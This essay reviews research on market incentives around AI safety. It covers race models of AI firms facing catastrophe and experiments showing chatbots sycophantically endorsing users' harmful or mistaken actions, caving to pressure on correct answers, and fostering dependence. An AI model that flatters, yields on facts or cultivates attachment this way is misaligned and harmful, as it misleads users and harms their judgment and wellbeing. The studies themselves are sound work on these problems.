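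The model's provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency then decides how much safety training to add for its own chatbot, and finally the agencies compete for customers. More training always reduces accidents, but by less and less.

Tsoy finds that the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take business from its rivals. It counts that business as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains nothing from it. If m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are, a small cut in an agency's accident costs is worth

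(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

times as much to the agency as to the industry. With γ at 0.5, this is 1.3 for two agencies and 2.3 for five.

But the level that maximises industry profit is a low standard, because it leaves out the customers. Tsoy also compares the agencies' spending with the level that is best for companies and customers together, leaving aside any direct harm that accidents do to customers. By his formula, two agencies never exceed that level, and five exceed it only if γ is above about 0.59. If training can prevent most of the direct harm, counting that harm usually raises the best level further.

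Adding competing agencies can also make the chatbots less safe. Each agency's profits shrink as more enter, so each has less to gain from safety. Total safety rises again only when there are so many agencies that it is worthwhile for the provider to do all the safety training itself.

The provider may spend too little on safety training because it pays the whole cost but recovers only part of the benefit through fees. For example, it might charge a flat subscription, capture half of the benefit, and need four times as much data to double the value of its training to the agencies. In that case, while the agencies still do some training of their own, the provider collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would pay for more as a group, but each negotiates alone.

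This does not necessarily make the chatbots less safe. The agencies make up the shortfall with their own training, which costs more, until they reach the level of safety they would have chosen anyway. The chatbots end up less safe when it would have been best for the provider to go beyond that level.

These results apply to accidents that hurt the agency. Bad advice about a cancelled booking hurts it because the customer complains, but flattery that pleases the customer and harms him later does not. When an AI company sells an assistant directly to the public, there is also no intermediary with a reason to look for faults. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks.

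### Buying a product that endangers everyone

Catastrophic risk is an externality, so even an informed, far-sighted buyer can ignore it. Katja Grace's *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) gives the example of someone who needs a lawyer and can hire a human for $10,000 or an AI system for $100. She believes that such systems have bad goals and that giving them resources is gradually disempowering humanity, and she cares about this. But her purchase adds very little to the problem, so she hires the AI.

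Suppose, for illustration, that her purchase raises the chance of human extinction by one in a trillion, and that each of the world's eight billion people values their own life at $10 million. The expected cost to humanity is $80,000, about eight times the $9,900 she saves, but her own share of that cost is only a thousandth of a cent. She would refuse the AI lawyer only if she gave strangers' losses at least about an eighth of the weight she gives her own, and few people give strangers that much weight when they shop.

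If all eight billion people bought the AI lawyer once, the added risk of extinction would be 0.8 percent. Each person would save $9,900 but take on an expected loss of $80,000. A person could therefore sensibly buy the AI lawyer and also vote to ban it. Learning more about the danger would strengthen their reasons to vote for the ban but would hardly change what they buy.

Someone deciding whether to use AI systems that could contribute to a catastrophe has even less reason to refuse if she expects others to use them enough to cause it anyway. AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to someone deciding whether to call off the largest AI project to date. He thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the project's model is the dangerous one. He values humanity's future highly, but not enough to accept a huge blow to his career for a 1 percent chance of saving it.

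The argument is weaker for a danger that a few buyers could cause or prevent. A government choosing a system to control its weapons might noticeably change the risk and would bear much more of the harm. A consumer choosing between assistants almost never has that much influence.

### Whether the fear of ruin restrains sellers

In a 2016 race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, developers decide once how careful to be, and they may sacrifice safety to finish first. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield describe a similar problem without a formal model. According to the summary in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), companies all end up spending less on safety than they would like, while their places in the race stay about the same.

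Researchers have also modelled races between AI companies as games. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The unsafe choice earns 1.4 points more that round, whatever the rival does, and the company that makes the most progress wins a prize of 100. The only drawback of unsafe choices is a risk that builds up and takes effect later. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind.

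A catastrophe such as human extinction would also ruin the AI company that caused it, unlike factory smoke, which can make the neighbours ill while the factory prospers. The company's owners and staff therefore have a selfish reason to be careful, even if customers never ask them to be.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when competing AI firms have a strong enough reason to slow down. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than AI development at full speed. When the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own system improves and less as its rival's does.

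When the risk of ruin is low, selfish firms race. When it is high, racing cannot last, and the firms can hold each other to the pace of safety research. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

The model's formulas determine how much danger the two firms would accept. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if they raced and by 5 percent if they kept to the pace of safety research. With a constant risk of disaster, racing pays better for both until that risk exceeds 5 percent a year. Below that level, they would race even if they could sign a binding agreement to slow down. A 5 percent annual risk means a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years, and the calculation leaves out the harm to people outside the two firms.

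Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that develops a system privately can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer this delay is, the more tempting it is for a firm to abandon restraint. The firms in their model also agree on how large the risk is. A company that thinks its rivals exaggerate the danger would have less reason to slow down.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies that would all lose what they have at stake in a catastrophe. In the main scenario, they still race through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 percent. The companies race because one that slows down alone reduces only the danger from its own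 research, shares that benefit with its rivals, and risks losing the prize for commercial leadership to one of them.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario, then sets the strength of the contest for the prize so that racing at that speed makes sense. The figures are therefore not forecasts, and although the model offers a possible explanation for such a race, it cannot show that companies would run one. At that speed, another month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Without the prize, a company would delay a month for a reduction of only 0.75 points, even while ignoring its rivals' losses. The fear of ruin would therefore slow these companies considerably if winning mattered less.

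The two models differ partly because Gan's companies each choose a fixed share of computing power for research, so they cannot reward a rival's restraint or punish one that abandons it, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. Real companies can react to each other but see only part of what their rivals are doing, so real competition probably falls somewhere between the two models.

Neither model allows customers to reward caution. Gan's model leaves out competition for sales, and in Fudenberg and Koh's a better system always earns more. Customers who avoided companies that ran ahead of safety research would make racing less profitable. If these customers cut the extra growth from racing in the two-firm example from 5 percentage points to 2, the firms would prefer to slow down together once the risk passed 2 percent a year instead of 5. But that would take a great many customers,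 each of whom faces the same choice as the woman who needed a lawyer.

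## Experiments on whether users prefer flattering AI

The woman who hires a dangerous AI lawyer passes nearly all of the risk on to other people, but someone whose assistant flatters him suffers much of the harm himself. Competition could therefore protect him if he disliked flattery enough to switch assistants. Two studies from 2026 tested whether people dislike flattery, with seemingly conflicting results. In one, participants preferred a flattering assistant to a disapproving one. In the other, participants slightly preferred an ordinary assistant to one that flattered them more.

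### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues, Science, March 2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39 percent of the time, and the models did so about 87 percent of the time. The models were also given 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and they sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases. They endorsed 47 percent of actions that were deceptive, illegal or otherwise harmful.

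These rates count only replies that clearly took a side, typically 885 of the 3,027 replies to general requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful actions. The headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49 percent more often than humans did, must also be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. The 2025 preprint covered two of them, with 1,604 people. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from a Reddit post whose readers had blamed the writer, and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model for eight rounds. One version of the model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial products do, and the other disapproved of users' actions.

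| Experiment | People | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect of flattery on willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants who received disapproving replies also apologised or admitted fault more often when they wrote to the other person (75 percent, compared with 50 percent of those who received flattering replies).

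Even so, people preferred the flattering version. They rated its replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and trusted it 6 to 9 percent more. Their stated likelihood of returning was 13 percent higher. Many described the flattering replies as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in the reply but did not weaken its effect on their judgment.

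Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Their experiments had no group that received neutral replies or no advice, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more self-righteous and how much from disapproval making them less so. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have had little to apologise for.

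### Advice about economic decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30. The tasks included estimating a tax bill, dividing money between savings and a stock fund, and choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided at once, while others chatted for a few minutes before deciding, either with an ordinary chatbot or with one told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

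Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the more sycophantic version.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, the two groups' choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart (the standard deviation measures how widely choices vary). After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, people who had leaned toward the higher option chose 0.113 standard deviations lower than without a chat, and those who had leaned toward the lower option chose 0.103 higher. This narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed it by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

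Part of the narrowing may come from randomness alone, because three tasks offered only two options, and any added randomness in those choices brings the groups closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices with people's certainty about which option was better, the overall narrowing fell to 0.13. Still, 82 percent of the 249 researchers they surveyed had predicted that the chats would widen the gap, though the survey had just asked them about sycophancy, which may have influenced their predictions.

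Conlon and Schwardmann favour the explanation that people learn from the advice while allowing for its slant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman leans toward sending $2.00, while the chatbot's information supports $1.00. The chatbot shifts its advice 40 cents toward her view and suggests $1.40. If she expects that shift, she subtracts it, gives the result and her own view equal weight, and sends $1.50. If a more flattering chatbot suggests $1.80, she still subtracts only 40 cents and sends $1.70. The more flattering advice still moves her away from her first leaning, but by 30 cents instead of 50.

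People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did. That fits this explanation, since regular users should know best how much AI flatters.

After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one for a future task. The extra flattery lowered its ratings for usefulness by 0.07 points and for enjoyment by 0.03 points on five-point scales. It also lowered the share who wanted the same chatbot again by 1.5 percentage points, from about 65 percent, though this drop is significant only at the 10 percent level. The model they used had a larger effect. Participants rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o and were more than five percentage points more likely to want it again.

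The choice to use a chatbot again had real but small consequences, because it took effect for only one participant in a hundred and determined a single conversation of a few minutes. Asking for a different chatbot changed both the instructions and the underlying model, so participants could not ask only for less flattery.

### Whether models are becoming more flattering

If competition rewarded more and more flattery, newer models should flatter more than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages, two for each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About 74 percent were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than its more flattering version. The first few models flattered somewhat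 less than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024.

This is good evidence that companies are not steadily competing to make their AI more flattering, but it doesn't explain why. Companies may have found the level of flattery that users like best. They may also be holding back to avoid the kind of embarrassment OpenAI suffered when it withdrew a GPT-4o update for being too sycophantic.

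The survey also measured only first replies to questions about economic decisions, so it could not show whether models had become more flattering about quarrels or late in long conversations. In 27 percent of cases, the reply contained no identifiable consideration on either side. Conlon and Schwardmann counted these replies as balanced, which may hide some differences between models.

### Why the two results seem to clash

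The two studies compared different amounts of flattery.

| | Cheng, Lee and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Less flattering version | Disapproved of the user's actions | About as flattering as products on the market |
| More flattering version | About as flattering as products on the market | More flattering than any of the 102 models |
| Subject | Personal quarrels | Mostly economic decisions |
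| Evidence of preference | Ratings and stated intention to return | Ratings and a choice that sometimes took effect |
| Preferred version | The more flattering one | The less flattering one, by a small margin |

In both studies, people preferred roughly the amount of flattery they already get from AI products. The results are compatible if people like an assistant more as it becomes more flattering, up to about the present level, and slightly less if it flatters them more than that.

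The topic could also explain the difference. Someone working out a tax bill wants the right answer, whereas someone describing a quarrel may want sympathy. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were more eager to consult AI about tasks with a correct answer than about moral ones. People might want very little flattery about money and a lot about their relationships, in which case there is no single level they prefer.

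The difference between stated intentions and real choices explains less of the disagreement between the two studies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked people whether they would return but never had them choose, and people do not always do what they say they will. But both studies also collected ordinary ratings, and those gave opposite results too.

A company seems to lose much more by flattering too little than by flattering too much. In the quarrel experiments, participants' intention to return was 13 percent higher with the flattering model, while extra flattery in the economic tasks lowered ratings and repeat demand by only about 1 to 2 percent. The comparison is rough because disapproving of someone's behaviour is a bigger change than adding a few supportive arguments. But if it is even approximately right, a company that does not know how much flattery its users prefer has a commercial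 reason to err on the side of more.

### Experiments with several kinds of assistant

The best test of whether users prefer a middle level of flattery varies the amount of flattery while keeping the topic the same. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did this with 200 Americans, who each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Each participant talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, a second to flatter mildly, and a third to flatter strongly. The fourth had no special instructions.

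People were least satisfied with the objective version, which averaged 3.76 out of five, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. It also scored lower for respect and trust. Neither flattering version differed significantly from the ordinary one on any of these ratings. Ratings seem to level off rather than fall as flattery increases beyond the ordinary level, although with about 50 people in each group, the experiment could not have detected a drop as small as the one in Conlon and Schwardmann's study.

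In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 participants hold short conversations about a personal problem with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without knowing which was which. When asked which assistant they would most want to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the flattering one. These participants were especially likely to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely than participants who chose another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

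The researchers removed validating language from the neutral assistant's replies in a second step, which made it less flattering than an ordinary product. The experiment therefore does not show whether people want more flattery than they already get. But 45 percent of participants chose the neutral or challenging assistant, which suggests that a less flattering product could attract a large minority.

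People also prefer chatbots that agree with them about politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to interact with them. They also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that users allow for an assistant's slant, although they may do so in other cases, such as when estimating a tax bill.

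### Which parts of flattery people like

People like some forms of flattery more than others. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings separated into excitement, obsequiousness and uncritical agreement. Participants tended to think well of excited chatbots and badly of obsequious ones, which seemed eager to please or flattered excessively. They had mixed views of uncritical agreement.

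This may explain why more flattery can put users off. A chatbot instructed to flatter gushes more as well as agreeing more, and people notice the gushing. Competition might then push companies to remove the gushing but leave the uncritical agreement, which is harder to notice and probably does more harm. However, the participants in this study read other people's conversations, and praise may seem less excessive to the person receiving it.

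Complaints on Reddit fit this explanation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed posts and comments from the second half of 2025 in a forum about ChatGPT. Many users found the constant praise irritating. Some proposed business ideas they knew were bad, or asked rival products the same question, and caught the chatbot agreeing too readily. Others, especially people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, sought out the affirmation.

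People who post complaints are not typical users, but their methods show that competition can work when users are able to judge the answer. Someone who tests an AI with a deliberately bad idea already knows what it should say. Someone who asks whether he was wrong in a quarrel doesn't, so for him the advice remains a credence good, whose quality he can't judge even after receiving it.

An assistant that is encouraging but presents both sides might be popular and do less harm than a sycophantic one. Rathje and colleagues found that people enjoyed sycophantic chatbots because of the validation, while one-sided facts made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. Similarly, in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattering language did.

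A warm tone alone is unlikely to offset the appeal of flattery. In the first experiment on imagined quarrels, people trusted the adviser's integrity more when its replies were flattering, and warmth reduced that advantage. Warmth had no significant effect on how people rated the replies' quality or on whether they would return.

### What the preferred level costs users

Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that AI advice today tends to improve judgment. Their evidence is strongest for tasks with a correct answer, where the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. On other tasks, a narrower gap does not necessarily mean better decisions, because two people may have good reasons to give a stranger different amounts.

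They also compared flattering advice with no advice rather than with balanced advice. Across their tasks and chatbots, each additional percentage point in the share of supporting considerations was associated with the gap narrowing by about 0.011 standard deviations less. If the same relationship holds at lower levels of flattery, a chatbot that gave equal numbers of arguments for and against would have narrowed the gap by about 0.35 standard deviations instead of 0.22. By this rough estimate, ordinary flattery removed more than a third of the effect that balanced advice would have had.

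*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with unbiased information on a task where people had to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Only 5.9 percent of those who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw random examples that fitted it. A chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses had the same effect as the ordinary one. So ordinary AI advice can be better than none on some tasks and much worse than unbiased evidence on others.

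Naveed and Fain measured another cost by having a simulated user repeatedly push each version of their model toward a wrong answer.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% |

All four versions did about equally well on general knowledge questions without such pressure, so the instructions changed how easily the model yielded to pressure rather than its general knowledge. But the pressure came from a standard test, not from the people who rated the assistants. In a separate experiment, 198 people revised emails with help from the same four versions, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably between versions.

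The size of the harm is less certain for personal quarrels. In a further test with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a flattering assistant did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. Much of the effect in the Science study may therefore have come from the benefits of hearing disapproval. If so, ordinary flattery still leaves users worse off, because they miss advice that would have made them more willing to apologise.

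A company might be able to make its assistant somewhat less flattering without losing much user satisfaction. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the objective version scored 0.64 points lower on satisfaction than the ordinary one, after adjustment for differences between participants. If satisfaction is highest at the ordinary level of flattery and falls with the square of the distance from it, an assistant halfway between the two would lose only a quarter as much, or 0.16 points. But none of these experiments tested an assistant only slightly less flattering than those on the market, which is the change a cautious company would be most likely to try.

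## Studies that follow AI users over weeks or after they act on advice

In single conversations, people tend to prefer about as much flattery as assistants on the market already give them. If that preference faded with use, competition could still reward a less flattering assistant, because users can switch products within minutes. Researchers have therefore followed users for several weeks, and in a few cases for a year or more, to see whether experience changes what they want.

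### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. A "relationship-seeking" chatbot jokes, expresses emotion, claims experiences of its own and shows interest in the user's life. A "relationship-avoiding" one is formal and impersonal.

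Users can talk a model out of written instructions about its style, so the researchers changed the model's internal processing instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. From thousands of paired replies, one friendly and one impersonal, the researchers trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes impersonal ones more likely. If A is the activations at one layer of the model and v is the vector, the steered model continues from

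A + λv

where λ (lambda) sets the dose. The trial used five versions of the model Llama-3.1-70B, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Within this range, most scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 2 to 5 percent of the unsteered model's, so participants were probably reacting to its manner more than to its competence. Higher doses also made the model more sycophantic.

A representative sample of 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

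After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points. About half of the narrowing came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking versions, and the rest from people growing to like the relationship-avoiding ones. Helpfulness ratings barely differed between the two at any stage. If the engagement gap had kept narrowing at the same pace, it would have closed after about 12 more conversations, but novelty may wear off fastest at the start, in which case it would take longer.

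Experience corrected part of the first impression. That helps the maker of a plainer assistant only if people use it for long enough, because the warm assistant's advantage is greatest when people first try the two.

People found the chatbot most engaging at a warmth level (λ) of 0.5 and less engaging at 1. By the researchers' measure, the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to a λ of 0.28. The study tested only five levels, so the peak is approximate, but companies may still have been able to make their assistants more appealing by making them warmer.

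#### Wanting more while liking less

Attachment followed a different course from enjoyment. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Those with relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot averaged 6 points higher. Sadness grew by about 2 points a week throughout the trial, and faster with warmer versions. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

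Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction psychologists apply to gambling and drugs, between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it. In 23 percent of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, though the evidence for that figure is borderline (p = 0.025, one-sided). For people who also discussed personal matters, the estimate is one in 11, with much stronger evidence.

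Most of the growth in sadness came in the final week, when an enjoyable, paid study was about to end. The approaching end could explain why everyone became sadder, but not why the increase was steeper with warmer versions. Relationship-seeking versions also raised people's stated intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points. A single session had no such effect a month later.

The warmth did not measurably improve emotional or social health. It improved people's mood just after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). Compared with a separate group who had used the chatbot only once, the personal group was no worse off and the policy group was better off. This suggests that the personal conversations did no harm but took time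 that could have gone to more beneficial ones. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions.

### Three weeks of flattery

Flattery may keep its appeal longer than friendliness does. In a trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations over three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or used no assistant. The assistants had the same instructions about tone and differed only in how they responded to the user's views. Participants chose from topics that involved something possibly unwise they were considering or had already done, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

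People with the flattering assistant felt better understood from the start than people with the neutral one, and this feeling grew faster. They also found its advice more helpful and were more willing to act on it. By the end, they were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

The two trials may have found different results on feeling understood because they varied different things. Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones, and half of their participants talked about policy. Ibrahim and colleagues kept the tone constant and varied how much the chatbot agreed with the user. People might tire of jokes and displays of emotion but still welcome agreement about their own problems, though no trial has directly compared the two over a month.

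Users of the flattering assistant were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of seven, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral assistant, although they spent just as much time with other people. The difference is small, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory, but it suggests how people could draw the wrong conclusion from their experience. Someone who finds his friends less satisfying after three weeks of flattery has little reason to blame the assistant. He may conclude that his friends don't understand him well and turn to the assistant more.

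### Time spent with ChatGPT

Companies often treat time spent with a product as a sign that people value it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined how time spent with a chatbot relates to wellbeing. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

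People used the chatbot longest with the expressive voice, at 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Because people were randomly assigned to these versions, the effect on time is causal. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who used text. So a design that keeps people talking longer does not necessarily make them worse off. But adjusting for time partly undoes the randomisation, because the version people used affected how long they talked. Voice and text users who spent equal time may therefore have differed in other ways.

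In the trial's best-known result, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. This is only a correlation, so heavy use may have caused these outcomes, or people having a bad month may have turned to the chatbot more. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and also socialised less, but the trial had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

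Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum, and this hardly changed over the four weeks. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours, or about whether participants would have cut down if they had been free to stop.

### What happens after the first month

A month is long enough for novelty to wear off but too short to reveal slow harm. A skill that halved every two years would decline by less than 3 percent in four weeks. The results from Kirk and colleagues make it unlikely that the warmer versions changed average emotional health by more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. A loss of 0.02 standard deviations a month would fit within that range. At a steady rate, it would add up to almost half a standard deviation after two years, though it could just as well level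 off.

In longer studies, researchers have had to do without random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports only correlations. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them answered a follow-up survey about a year later.

About a quarter of those who answered the second survey, 108 people, had stopped using the service. People who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it. These heavy users may have stayed because they valued the service most, or because they had become dependent on it. How long people had already been using chatbots made no clear difference to whether they stayed. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described the chatbot as some kind of companion rose from 173 to 217. Nearly two thirds of the original users did not answer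 the second survey, and people who had quit may have been especially likely to ignore it.

People who used chatbots more heavily at the second survey reported lower wellbeing, and spending less time with other people statistically accounted for most of that link. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots displace human company. But they measured all three in the same survey, so loneliness could equally have come first. Chatbot use at the first survey had no direct link with wellbeing a year later.

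In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sought stronger evidence of cause and effect without running a trial. They collected Reddit posts by users of Replika, a companion chatbot, from the year before and the year after each person first posted in a Replika forum. They then compared the changes with those in similar people who discussed ChatGPT and its rivals, discussed voice assistants, or never posted about AI assistants. Replika users came to write more about grief and about other people, but also used more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

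This method removes stable differences between the groups, but it cannot rule out that people joined a Replika forum just as their lives were getting worse. Yuan and colleagues also identified users by phrases such as "my Replika", which probably over-represented people who were already attached to it. In 18 interviews, users described emotional support and a chance to practise social skills, as well as over-reliance and withdrawal.

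### Second thoughts about advice

Users may learn more from acting on advice than from spending time with an assistant. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. But people do not follow advice blindly. The paper also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

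Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate an AI's answer twice. The first request comes straight after the conversation. The second comes when the user opens an email on the same subject, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. When they changed their minds, they mostly became more critical:

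| What people rated | Lower the second time | Higher the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 36 | 18 |
| Trust | 32 | 8 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 20 | 3 |
| Harmfulness | 0 | 15 |

Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and with five ratings tested, one such result could easily arise by chance. An email on the same subject also does not prove that the person had acted on the advice.

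In the interviews, one participant described confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, until one of them pointed out that it was no longer in force. Another cooked from an AI's recipe, needed YouTube to make sense of it, and got less food than expected. In both cases, something outside the conversation exposed the fault, which seldom happens with advice about a quarrel. Second thoughts also did not clearly change behaviour. In daily check-ins, Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that people kept agreeing with the AI and acting on its recommendations.

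Ratings of real conversations support the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations in which an AI might weaken users' grip on reality or replace their own judgment. Users gave these conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. When there were signs that the AI had distorted users' value judgments or actions, ratings fell well below average, and users often expressed regret. But when there were signs that it had distorted their beliefs about reality, ratings stayed above average, possibly because users who still held those false beliefs had no reason to complain.

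#### Asking people what they want an answer for

People's choices can also change when they think about a longer-term goal. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes answers that give the user a verdict, a decision or a finished message from answers that help her work out her own. For example, if she asks whether to do a PhD, an assistant can say yes, or it can describe the programmes and ask what draws her to research.

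The researchers trained models to give less directive answers and showed pairs of answers to 198 people. Participants chose the less directive answer 46 percent of the time when asked simply which they preferred, and 53 percent of the time when asked which would help people develop their own interpretation. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is 2 to 13 percentage points.

The wording of the question therefore matters, but people split almost evenly even with the goal of self-discovery in mind. Participants also judged answers to other people's questions and did not face the consequences, so the experiment measures how people choose when reminded of a goal but not what they learn from experience.

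Better evidence about experience comes from 52 people who let the same researchers' software classify their chat histories. The histories contained more than 140,000 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Among each person's subjective personal questions, the odds of asking for a verdict rather than help with thinking rose by about 40 percent a year. Changes in the models may explain part of this increase.

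Many of the 52 donors learned more about their habits from a report on their own messages than from years of using AI. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent kind of request, and 35 expressed surprise after seeing the report. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount. Nineteen intended to ask for fewer verdicts, but Cheng and colleagues did not check whether they did. The donors were unusual in using AI for personal matters and agreeing to share their histories.

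### Losing skills without noticing

Lost skills are even harder to notice, because an assistant can keep a person's work at the same standard while their ability declines. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which software developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those with AI were not significantly more productive, and they scored 17 percent lower on later tests of understanding, code reading and debugging. Developers kept their skills if they asked the AI about concepts or adapted its suggestions by hand, but not if they simply delegated the work.

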